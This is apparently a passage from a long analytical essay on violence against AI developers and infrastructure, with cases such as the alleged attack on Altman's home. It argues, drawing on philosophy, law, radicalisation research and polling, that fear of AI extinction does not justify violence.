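Intent is a better measure, where there is evidence of it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. The gunmen in Genoa shot Adinolfi in the leg, which suggests they meant to wound him, and the arsonists at Meudon targeted a building site. If the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, the attack motivated by fear of extinction was meant to be deadlier than the anarchist attacks in the table, although it did less harm than the shooting in Genoa.

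#### Organisation

The clearest difference is in organisation. The Vulkangruppe has campaigned under the same name for about 15 years. The attacks on Tesla dealerships in 2025 followed a call on anarchist blogs, under the slogan "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla". Lubrano thinks calling the recent incidents a coordinated international campaign would be misleading, but an anarchist who burns a data centre has a movement that will publish a claim of responsibility and may imitate the attack.

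Moreno-Gama and Kirchner had nothing like this. The campaign groups they had joined were committed to nonviolence and expelled them. Similarly, the neighbours who opposed the data centre in Indianapolis condemned the shooting. Some strangers online praised the attack on Altman's home, but no network is known to have claimed responsibility for an attack meant to prevent human extinction.

The Vulkangruppe's 13 attacks alone far outnumber the single attack attributed to fear of extinction. The comparison is a little unfair, because anarchists publish their reasons, which makes their attacks easy to classify, while someone who burns a phone mast may never explain why. Even so, fear of extinction would look like a common motive for violence against technology only if a large number of attacks turned out to be misclassified.

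## Why the argument from extinction risk to violence fails

Fear of extinction seems to be a rare motive for violence, but some critics of the AI-risk argument think it ought to be a common one. Anyone who really believed that AI would kill everyone, they say, would use force to stop it. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. AI development carries a serious chance of killing everyone.
2. Attacking the people who build AI would lower that chance.
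3. No lawful action would lower it as much.
4. It is permissible to harm a few people in order to save everyone.

All four claims have to be true, and the AI-risk argument supports only the one about danger. Even the most likely targets have accepted a version of that claim. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

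In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky compares reasoning from extinction risk to violence with killing puppies because your child has cancer. Killing puppies will not cure the child, however certain the diagnosis. One reader replied that an attacker would not recognise himself in this, because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas AI executives do speed up AI. The reader suggested comparing him to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. That is a fairer comparison, but the bomber would still have to show that the bombing would work.

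Whether AI is dangerous depends on facts about AI, which don't change when an attacker acts on a belief in extinction risk. Some critics nonetheless conclude that the belief must be false, or that nobody should express it, because it might lead somebody to violence.

### Disagreement about the danger

Nobody knows how likely extinction is. Kraus, who reviewed the best-known book on the subject for Lawfare, lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

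In an online discussion of an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader put the risk of extinction at about 1%. The reader thought Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide ban was deranged at that level of risk, but that everyone would support it at 50%. Another reader answered that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify decades of safety research. Either reader might be right about policy, but the probability of extinction, whether 1% or 50%, is not evidence that an attack could help.

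Disagreement also affects who is likely to attack. Most people who worry about AI could correctly decide that violence would do harm, but a single person who disagrees could still throw a firebomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why that person is likely to be badly mistaken.

Suppose an attack would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale, and five well-meaning people estimate that value independently. Their estimates are −1.8, −1.5, −1.2, −0.9 and +0.4, which average exactly −1, so the group as a whole has judged correctly. The four with negative estimates do nothing, but the fifth, who made the largest error, carries out the attack.

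The problem gets worse as the number of people grows. In the model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a positive one and an 84% chance of refraining. The chance that all *N* people refrain is 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>.

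| People who could act | Chance that at least one wrongly does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and each person is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

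A person who understands the problem should demand much stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also suggest the simpler rule of deferring to laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who followed it could still argue that AI will kill everyone, but would not attack anybody.

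The model assumes that people make errors independently, but people who worry about AI often read the same writers and may make the same mistakes. The figures in the table are therefore too high for a group of a given size, though many more than 20 people believe that AI may cause extinction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission often benefits society. Inventors and whistleblowers are examples of people who do this. But Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse for irreversible actions, and killing is irreversible.

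The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If several of them can build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first. This is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but not for another group acting on its own judgement.

### What an attack would change

Yudkowsky's main argument against violence is that everyone who builds AI is replaceable. He writes that if Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders stopped its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. No single researcher holds the secret to superintelligence, so if the person about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

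He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success has some value. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, reduces carbon emissions a little. But if AI will kill everyone once it becomes capable enough, shutting down 5% of AI research slightly delays everyone's death rather than saving 5% of the population.

Individuals probably matter more than Yudkowsky claims. The head of a company can influence how much it spends on safety and how quickly it releases a model, and a delay could be useful if researchers used the time well. But the delay from an attack would probably be very short. A firebomb at an executive's gate would be unlikely to delay dangerous capabilities even as much as Anthropic did in November 2026, when it postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the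 Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this postponement would delay those capabilities by only two or three days.

Even though extinction would be enormously bad, the chance of slightly reducing the risk doesn't justify killing someone, because the high stakes magnify the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success. If an attack lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save an average of 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, but if it raised the chance by the same amount, an average of 80,000 more would die. Nobody can measure so small an effect or even tell whether it would be good or bad.

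An attack could raise the risk in several ways, including by discrediting people who argue for caution. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blamed "AI doomers" in general for the attack on Altman. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026) called it "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" and described Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI member, although PauseAI says he only used its public chat server. PauseAI complained that commentators had used the attack to portray the whole movement as extremist.

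These writers may have disliked the movement already, so their articles are weak evidence that the attack changed many minds. Some people reacted in the opposite way. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Instagram comments largely cheered the attack on. He thought the commenters' reasons had nothing to do with extinction.

Yudkowsky says nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often than violent ones, especially in countries with functioning police. Research on protest supports this, but not conclusively. A reader who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protest does not work, but only 40% confident that it backfires. Another reader objected that violent movements that win often hide or excuse their violence afterwards, which would make violence look less effective than it is. That may be true of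 revolutions, but a revolution in one country would not stop AI development in others.

An attack would probably also make it harder for critics and laboratories to cooperate. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that many people building AI systems expected a catastrophe, and that more of them would say so in private than in public. After an attack, employees who agree with outside critics might keep quiet for fear of seeming to sympathise with the attacker, and their employers would have reason to treat critics as a security risk. It is unclear how far this happened in 2026.

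Past attacks did not stop the research they targeted. Computing advanced throughout Kaczynski's 17 years of bombing, and Mexican scientists continued their nanotechnology research after the letter bombs of 2011.

Yudkowsky directs another argument at young people who might see themselves as humanity's defenders. Some supporters of faster AI development have taunted people who fear extinction for not being violent. He thinks they do this because violence would help their side, and that they would be afraid to encourage it if it threatened AI progress. Some may only have wanted to make their opponents look insincere, but it would still be foolish to take advice about how to stop AI from people who want to speed it up.

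### What lawful action could achieve

The people who most want to stop AI development are trying to do it by law. MIRI has drafted a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian MPs that countries should develop the ability to make, verify and enforce an agreement to stop advancing AI, according to openparliament.ca. He admitted that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

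Lawful pressure has had some small successes. When American politicians asked Yudkowsky about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. The politicians later added a restriction on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky thinks his reply may have had some effect, though he is the only source for the exchange.

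AI companies and governments have also proposed limits. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a system for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause, which the writer in Dispatches dismissed as a "throwaway response to a looming apocalypse". Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

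None of this is a ban, since Anthropic delayed its model voluntarily and Burnham has only made a proposal. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two could reasonably doubt that diplomats will act in time. But even a lawful campaign with a small chance of success is better than an attack with no realistic chance, so pessimism about politics is not a reason for violence.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that what is lawful is not always just. The English Parliament fought Charles I because it thought he was breaking the law, and a state can suppress every peaceful means of opposing it. This is a serious argument about tyranny, but it has little force in countries where opponents of AI can publish books, lobby legislators, go to court and stand for election.

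### Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*

The accusation that AI-risk advocates secretly favour violence often goes back to an essay Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just released an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

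He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the biggest computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and set a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

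He was writing about what states should do, and nowhere suggested that individuals should attack anybody. But his proposal went beyond enforcing a treaty against its signatories, since it also allowed strikes on countries that had not signed.

The essay alarmed many readers. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his plan would probably cause. One person commented under a copy of the essay on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, that it was time to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism. Naive utilitarianism is the habit of accepting any act, however extreme, if a rough calculation favours it.

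Other critics thought the essay implied that individuals could use violence too. If preventing superintelligence is worth the risk of a nuclear war that might kill millions, they argued, it must also be worth killing one executive. Some misquoted Yudkowsky as calling for people to bomb or "nuke" data centres.

Yudkowsky replied in two notes, on 30 and 31 March. In the first, he said that every law ultimately rests on force and that he had wanted to be honest about the consequences of his proposal. He compared it with local planning rules, many of which he thinks are wrong. He knows that the state enforces them, but he does not endorse shooting a councillor who upholds them.

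In the second, he explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should be willing to strike a nuclear-armed country's data centre with conventional weapons even if that country threatened to retaliate. He thought they should announce this clearly in advance, because misunderstandings about when a country will fight have started wars.

He admitted that attacking a country that had signed nothing would be "extraordinary", but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned that strike, so it is poor evidence that such force is lawful. Critics therefore have good reason to reject the plan, but much less reason to treat it as permission for individual violence. The plan requires governments to act together and warn everyone beforehand, and one man with a firebomb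 cannot meet either condition.

The controversy continued despite the replies, and Yudkowsky was still explaining the sentence about airstrikes after the attack on Altman. He said *TIME* had given him only a day to write the essay, but he had thought that part was clear.

### Whether it could be right to harm a few to save everyone

Even if someone could reduce the risk of extinction by killing an AI executive, many moral philosophers would object that people have rights that others may not violate to produce a better result. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs.

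A defender of violence could answer that an executive, unlike the patient, is helping to create the danger. Some philosophers think that people responsible for an unjust threat can lose some of their protection against harm. But they usually add that the harm must be necessary to stop the threat, and attacking someone replaceable would not stop it. Attackers also endanger people who have no responsibility for the threat. Altman has a small child, and Kaczynski's bombs injured a secretary and an assistant who opened parcels meant for others.

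Other philosophers think preventing a large enough catastrophe can justify violating almost any right. On that view, rights alone would not rule out killing one person to save eight billion, but the killer would need very good evidence that the killing would save them.

Rule consequentialists instead judge an act by what would happen if people generally accepted the rule behind it. A rule that allowed people to kill anyone they sincerely believed was endangering humanity would also allow killings by people who were mistaken. Opponents of vaccines could use it to justify killing, as could ITS.

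People who want AI to advance faster could make a similar argument for violence. In the discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter argued that someone who thinks only superintelligence can cure ageing might see a 30-year ban as the mass killing of 1.9 billion people or more. According to Mowshowitz, some supporters of rapid AI development have threatened or called for violence on similar grounds. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said in April 2026 that an investor had called for violence against him. If each side could attack the other whenever it was convinced that lives were at stake, both would be in danger, and the attacks would not help anyone find out who was right.

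American law is stricter than some of these moral theories. In general, a person may use deadly force to defend others only if the force is necessary to stop an imminent threat, and an executive asleep at home does not pose one. Under California's standard jury instructions, a belief in future harm is not enough, however great or likely the harm seems.

The requirement that a danger be immediate before someone may use violence to stop it exists partly because people often make mistakes about the future. When a danger is not immediate, other people have time to examine the evidence and governments have time to act. Some people object that the requirement makes no sense if the last chance to prevent a disaster comes long before the disaster. But extinction from AI is a disputed forecast, and private individuals should not be allowed to use violence because of such a forecast.

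### The charge that advocates object only because violence would fail

Because Yudkowsky emphasizes that violence would not save the world, some critics say he must be willing to support it if it would. Others accuse AI-risk advocates of cowardice or insincerity for believing that AI will kill everyone yet condemning people who try to stop it by force.

Mowshowitz thinks this charge is a trap because no answer would satisfy the critics. They would call advocates dangerous for defending violence, but they accuse those who condemn it of lying about their beliefs. He writes that violence against AI developers is illegal and would not work, and that it "would be immoral even if it were effective." He says advocates talk so much about effectiveness because nearly everybody already agrees that such violence is wrong, while its futility is less obvious.

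Other leading advocates condemned the attack on Altman in moral terms. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable" and urged the authorities to hold those responsible to account. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Nate Soares of MIRI made the practical point that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

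Yudkowsky has said he relies on the practical argument because he wanted an answer that would also work for readers who don't accept that people who fear extinction can have ordinary morals. This seems sensible, because a person seriously considering an attack may already have decided that ordinary morality no longer applies. He might still be stopped by being told that an attack would help the companies he hates.

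The charge is partly fair to Yudkowsky, though. In his 2023 notes he wrote that "you can make a case for" John Brown, the American abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt. He evidently does not think that unlawful violence is always wrong. That view is common, and many people who admire Brown would never attack anyone, but it means that his objection to violence depends partly on facts about the AI industry. A reader convinced that one particular person was irreplaceable would no longer be persuaded by the argument from futility, and would need the moral and legal objections.

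## Whether talk of technological catastrophe leads to violence

Public warnings about extinction risk might make attacks more likely even if the risk does not justify violence, because people can act on bad arguments. Few researchers have tested this directly, and people who argue about it often mean different things when they say an idea "inspired" an attack.

### Five meanings of "inspired by"

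An attacker may have only come across an idea, or he may have quoted it, adopted it as one of his own reasons, copied the methods of someone who held it, or attacked because somebody urged him to. Each of these needs its own evidence. Quotation alone is weak evidence of motive. Breivik, for example, borrowed from Kaczynski's essay. Someone can also copy a parcel bomb without sharing the bomber's politics.

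| Meaning | ITS in 2011 | Moreno-Gama, if the allegations are true |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Clear: it named Kaczynski, Joy and Drexler | Clear: about two years in PauseAI's chat server |
| Quotation | Clear: it cited Joy and Drexler and praised Kaczynski | Some, including a phrase from science fiction |
| Adoption as a reason | Kaczynski's ideas, largely; grey goo, as one charge among many | Probable: he wrote about extinction and carried the document to the scene |
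| Copied method | Probable: bombs disguised as post | Partial: he talked about the killing of an executive but used a different weapon |
| Urging by others | Only Kaczynski's general call for revolution | None known; he allegedly urged others |

ITS had reasons for its attacks besides the fear of grey goo. According to ICCT, eco-extremists see their violence as an extension of nature, which they believe has to defend itself. People who think this way can justify an attack to themselves without predicting a disaster.

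There is better evidence that a forecast of catastrophe motivated Moreno-Gama. Veilleux-Lepage cites a Substack post in which Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that the race to build AI was "likely to lead to human extinction". According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, he also called himself a "butlerian jihadist" on Instagram, a reference to the war against machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. No public evidence suggests that anyone urged him to attack.

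A person can adopt an idea as a reason for violence without being made violent by it, because someone who already wants to hurt people can usually find a reason.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko think researchers should study opinion and action separately. In a 2017 article, *Understanding Political Radicalization*, they describe two pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who do not care about a cause at its base, then sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and people who break the law, to terrorists.

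People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone near the top of one may be at the bottom of the other. Some join a violent group because of a friend, a grudge or a wish for excitement, and learn its ideology later. Many more hold a radical opinion and do nothing. McCauley and Moskalenko point to polls in which several per cent of American Muslims said suicide bombing could be justified. That would be tens of thousands of adults, but the authorities had arrested only hundreds for terrorism offences. By this estimate, about 99 in 100 people with the radical opinion never act on it.

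The gap should be even wider for the AI-risk argument, which includes no opinion about violence, so someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could still be a pacifist.

A study described by PsyPost found a similar gap in American politics. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement were more likely than others to justify political violence in the abstract, but no more likely to say they would personally shoot, injure or threaten someone.

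Rhetoric may still affect opinion. In survey experiments for *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political messages with or without mild violent metaphors, such as talk of "fighting" for a policy. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. But Kalmoe tested the style of messages, not their subject, and a forecast of extinction may contain no violent language.

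Research on 5G, the mobile phone technology, comes closer to the question. In 2020, after a false rumour linked 5G to COVID-19, people destroyed about 90 phone masts in the United Kingdom. Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in the UK for *Pylons Ablaze* (2020). People who believed such rumours tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to think violence was justified. The connection was strongest among the most paranoid people.

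Jolley and Paterson questioned people only once, so they could not tell whether the belief or the anger came first. Angry people may be drawn to a rumour because it gives them someone to blame.

The same problem affects a 2026 study quoted in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). The study found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Fear of technology may make people more willing to support violence, but isolation or distrust could cause both the fear and the support. People can also fear technology for many reasons besides extinction.

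### Illness and imitation

Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with 119 members of terrorist groups in *A False Dichotomy?* (2015). They found evidence of mental illness in about 32% of the lone actors and 3% of the group members, so the odds were more than 13 times higher for lone actors. Journalists may look harder for a diagnosis when an attacker acted alone, so the real difference could be smaller.

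Two-thirds of the lone actors had no known mental illness, and those who did could often prepare carefully. Corner and Gill therefore argue that an attacker can be both mentally ill and a terrorist. Their results are a reason to take the evidence of Moreno-Gama's psychosis seriously without assuming that his beliefs were irrelevant.

Publicity about one attack may also prompt another. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015) that each American mass killing with guns led to an average of 0.3 more, with the effect lasting about 13 days. If each of those had the same effect, one mass killing would lead to about 0.43 more in total (0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on). But Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found no clear evidence of short-term contagion among mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013, and rare events sometimes happen close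 together by chance.

The incidents of April 2026 look like a chain of this kind, but the shooting at Gibson's home in Indianapolis is very unlikely to have given Moreno-Gama the idea of attacking Altman's. The attack on Altman's home came four days after that shooting and five days before the warning of murder in Anthropic's lobby. However, Moreno-Gama was in San Francisco by the day of the shooting, and prosecutors say he had been planning for weeks.

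Imitation can also take much longer. ITS sent its first bomb 15 years after Kaczynski's arrest, and a model of effects lasting two weeks could not have detected that connection.

### What happened in earlier movements

Radical environmentalists and animal-rights activists also believed that enormous harm was under way and that governments were ignoring it. Jennifer Carson, Gary LaFree and Laura Dugan (2012) counted 1,069 crimes by such groups in the United States between 1970 and 2007, and classed 17% of them as terrorism. Nearly all were meant to damage property, and few were meant to hurt anyone.

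One likely reason is that these movements had rules, such as the Earth Liberation Front's instruction to take precautions against harming people and animals. But some animal-rights extremists, particularly in Britain, sent letter bombs to researchers or put bombs under their cars, and Veilleux-Lepage notes that several researchers left the field. People with similar beliefs about animals behaved very differently, which suggests that the beliefs alone did not determine how violent they became.

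Researchers have also studied whether a radical flank helps or harms the rest of its movement. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison.

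An earlier paper, *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement itself. These results are compatible, because a reader may dislike a movement more after hearing about vandalism and still think better of the members who did not take part.

Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist interviewed by Duffy, thought that AI's critics were gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people condemned the radical fringe. He said this a few days after the attack on Altman's home and did not claim to have measured it. If he is right, this might encourage a would-be attacker. But the experiments measured how people felt about groups they had read about, not whether violence changes what AI companies do.

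### Surveys about violence

No one seems to have published a survey on whether people think violence against AI companies or their staff is justified. The closest is a 2025 survey in which the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American organisation that studies online extremism, asked about murdering Donald Trump or Elon Musk. Members of the institute wrote in City Journal that the sample was nationally representative. Beliefnet reports that 31.6% of respondents thought killing Musk would be at least somewhat justified.

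This figure is weak evidence about attitudes to AI. Musk owns an AI company, but in early 2025 he was also cutting government programmes on Trump's behalf, and more respondents, 38.5%, saw some justification for killing Trump. Both percentages include people who saw only a slight justification.

An Emerson College poll in December 2024 found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson completely or somewhat acceptable. This is a worrying sign of how young Americans regard violence against executives, though people can approve of a stranger's killing in a poll without any consequence to themselves.

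Most other polls ask about politics in general, and the results depend heavily on the wording:

- In a poll reported by Montanaro (2025), in *Agreement that political violence may be necessary to right the country grows*, 30% of Americans agreed that people may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track.
- In the fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll (2025), 39% of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one circumstance. The figure was 28% if the government violated individual rights, but only 12% if an election was fraudulent.
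- For YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), pollsters asked 1,115 adults in late April 2026, after the attack on Altman's home, whether politicians could ever be justified in calling for violence against political enemies. Only 5% said yes.

Poll figures showing high support for political violence often shrink when researchers ask people what they mean. *Support for Violence in the U.S.* gives preliminary results from a September 2025 survey in which Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, repeated two YouGov questions with 502 Americans and had an AI interviewer ask them to explain their answers. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports that far fewer people endorsed violence than in the usual polls. Gallup warns that general questions may overstate support because many respondents are not thinking of assault or murder.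 Good Authority reports that most people want the attacker punished when researchers describe a specific attack.

Attitudes to AI and to violence also moved in different directions in 2026. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply, but *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Americans became less willing to support or commit political violence before the midterm elections. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a paper reporting the same decline in the middle of the year.

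This is evidence against the idea that growing hostility to AI was making the public as a whole more violent. It is much weaker evidence about a few unusual individuals, since a survey of several thousand people will probably include no future attackers.

### The theory that anger moves to visible people

Veilleux-Lepage offers a different explanation in *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in the journal *CTC Sentinel*. He argues that AI often harms people even though no identifiable person decided to harm them, and he calls this the "accountability gap". A company may automate a worker's job although no executive thought about that worker. A benefits office may refuse a claim because of a program whose designers finished it months earlier and knew nothing about the claimant.

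In his account, people who cannot find the person responsible turn their anger on whoever or whatever most visibly represents the system, such as a famous chief executive, a researcher, a local politician or a data centre. Rapid change makes this worse because courts, regulators and welfare systems take years to adapt. People then conclude that they have no lawful way to get help, and a few may turn to violence.

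His evidence is mostly historical. He compares people harmed by AI to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and to the people who attacked 5G masts. He also cites a fire in California in April 2026 that caused an estimated $500 million in damage. The warehouse worker accused of starting it complained about his pay and compared himself to Thompson's killer, but did not mention AI.

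Veilleux-Lepage anticipates the objection that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and hardly any attack anyone. He replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because an investigator can find a grievance in almost anybody's life.

The theory does have some consequences that researchers could check:

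- Attackers should choose people for their visibility, even when those people had little to do with the harm.
- When famous executives hire guards, attacks should shift to people and places with less protection.
- Attackers should come from many political backgrounds, and often from no organised movement.
- Places that give people a real chance to appeal against automated decisions should have less violence than similar places that do not.

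The known cases fit the theory only in part. Their politics vary, but Gibson had openly supported the data centre before someone shot at his home, so responsibility was not hidden. The Altman case fits less well, because the feared harm is human extinction, which has not happened, so there is no one to find who caused it. Veilleux-Lepage himself treats fear of extinction as a separate kind of grievance. Kaczynski chose scientists and executives as representatives of a system long before computers were deciding benefit claims, so attackers can choose targets this way without any accountability gap.

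Veilleux-Lepage wants companies and governments to identify who is responsible for each automated decision. That would help people appeal, but it would also give angry people the name of someone they might attack. The effect on violence would probably depend on whether the appeals worked.

### Who or what gets the blame

#### Campaigners' warnings

After the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco district attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences".

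This view is somewhat plausible. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama took a public argument seriously enough to write about it and bring what he wrote to the scene. Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI-safety writing can lead people to violence even if they don't distort it. Its writers already describe the danger, say who is creating it and admit that governments are failing. He thinks an attacker has to add only the belief that lawful action is hopeless.

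An attacker has to believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, that violence would work, and that it would be right. Leading campaigners publicly deny the last two. They can also reply that the chance of one listener in a very large number responding with violence is no reason to hide a danger they believe is real. Doctors and climate scientists face the same problem when they warn of dangers.

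Jason Wolfe, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to the idea that critics should keep quiet. He thought a few bad actors might have encouraged the violence, but he also thought it was wrong to lump all critics together as "doomers". He later read Lehane's full remarks and viewed them more favourably.

Campaigners can make the whole AI-risk argument, including the claim that "AI may kill everyone," without accusing a particular person of a crime in progress, as "this man is murdering your children" does. Kalmoe's experiments did not compare these two sentences, but they give some reason to expect that the accusation is riskier.

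#### The companies' own predictions

In 2014 Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer quotes both remarks and finds it odd that Altman would ask people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after a decade of talking this way. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) says the laboratories have also told the public to expect cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Nolan adds that fear can be effective marketing.

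The National reports that Veilleux-Lepage also blames "AI evangelism". He thinks vulnerable people may despair when executives describe enormous disruption as inevitable. A warning from someone developing the technology may be especially frightening, because that person knows it well and is still building it.

The companies have the same good reply as campaigners, which is that executives ought to disclose the dangers if they are real. According to Platformer, recent events show that the executives were being honest. It would be unfair to condemn them both for frightening the public and for hiding risks. No published extract from Moreno-Gama's document quotes an executive's warning, so any connection between such warnings and his alleged attack is a guess.

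#### Distrust of companies and government

Platformer argues that people who believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. It accuses OpenAI of weakening that belief by lobbying against a California safety bill and supporting an Illinois bill to limit its liability for serious harm.

Many young Americans distrust the heads of AI companies. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 69% said they did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI. The figure was 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to governments and armies.

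But most of these people are peaceful, and distrust can lead to apathy as well as anger. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey in four European countries, where people who felt that society shut out their group were more supportive of political violence, though other feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken the link. *Who Supports Political Violence?* (Armaly and Enders, 2024) found that a sense of being a victim was among the strongest predictors of support for violence in the United States, along with authoritarianism, populism and white identity. A general loss of trust in government is therefore too broad an explanation.

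Companies can also point out that lawful opposition sometimes succeeds, as when New York announced a moratorium on data centres in 2026. But people may not know about such victories, or may think they are too small to matter.

#### The example of Luigi Mangione

Moreno-Gama's remark about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" is evidence of interest in Thompson's killing. Many people online treated Mangione, the man charged with it, as a hero, and someone who wanted to be admired could have learnt from this that attacking an unpopular executive could win admiration.

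However, Moreno-Gama had been interested in AI risk since about 2024, and he could not have learned from the killing of an insurance executive that AI was dangerous. His alleged weapon was also different. Mangione's example may have suggested how to act on a fear Moreno-Gama already had. If so, it would help explain the choice of violence, which the AI-risk argument does not.

#### Illness

Moreno-Gama's alleged psychosis might explain the violence better than it explains the choice of target. Blaming illness can also be convenient for campaigners and companies, who would then have no reason to reconsider what they say. Most people with psychosis never attack anybody, so illness, like fear of AI, would be at most part of the cause.

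These accounts are compatible. A young man in a mental health crisis could have taken his fear from campaigners or executives, his hopelessness from politics and his plan from a murder in the news. There is public evidence of his fear and his interest in that murder, but most of the evidence of illness is not public.

Public opinion cannot settle the question either. In a survey for PRRI's *Political Violence in America*, 53% of Americans said harsh and violent political language contributes a lot to violence. Those respondents may be right, but they have no special knowledge of what motivated any particular attacker.

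### Why a handful of cases cannot settle the cause

Suppose a million people strongly believe AI will cause extinction, and one person in ten million would commit a serious attack over some cause in a given year regardless of their beliefs. The expected number of attackers among the million believers that year would be 0.1. A single attack would be ten times the expected number, but there would be nearly a 10% chance of at least one even if the belief had no effect.

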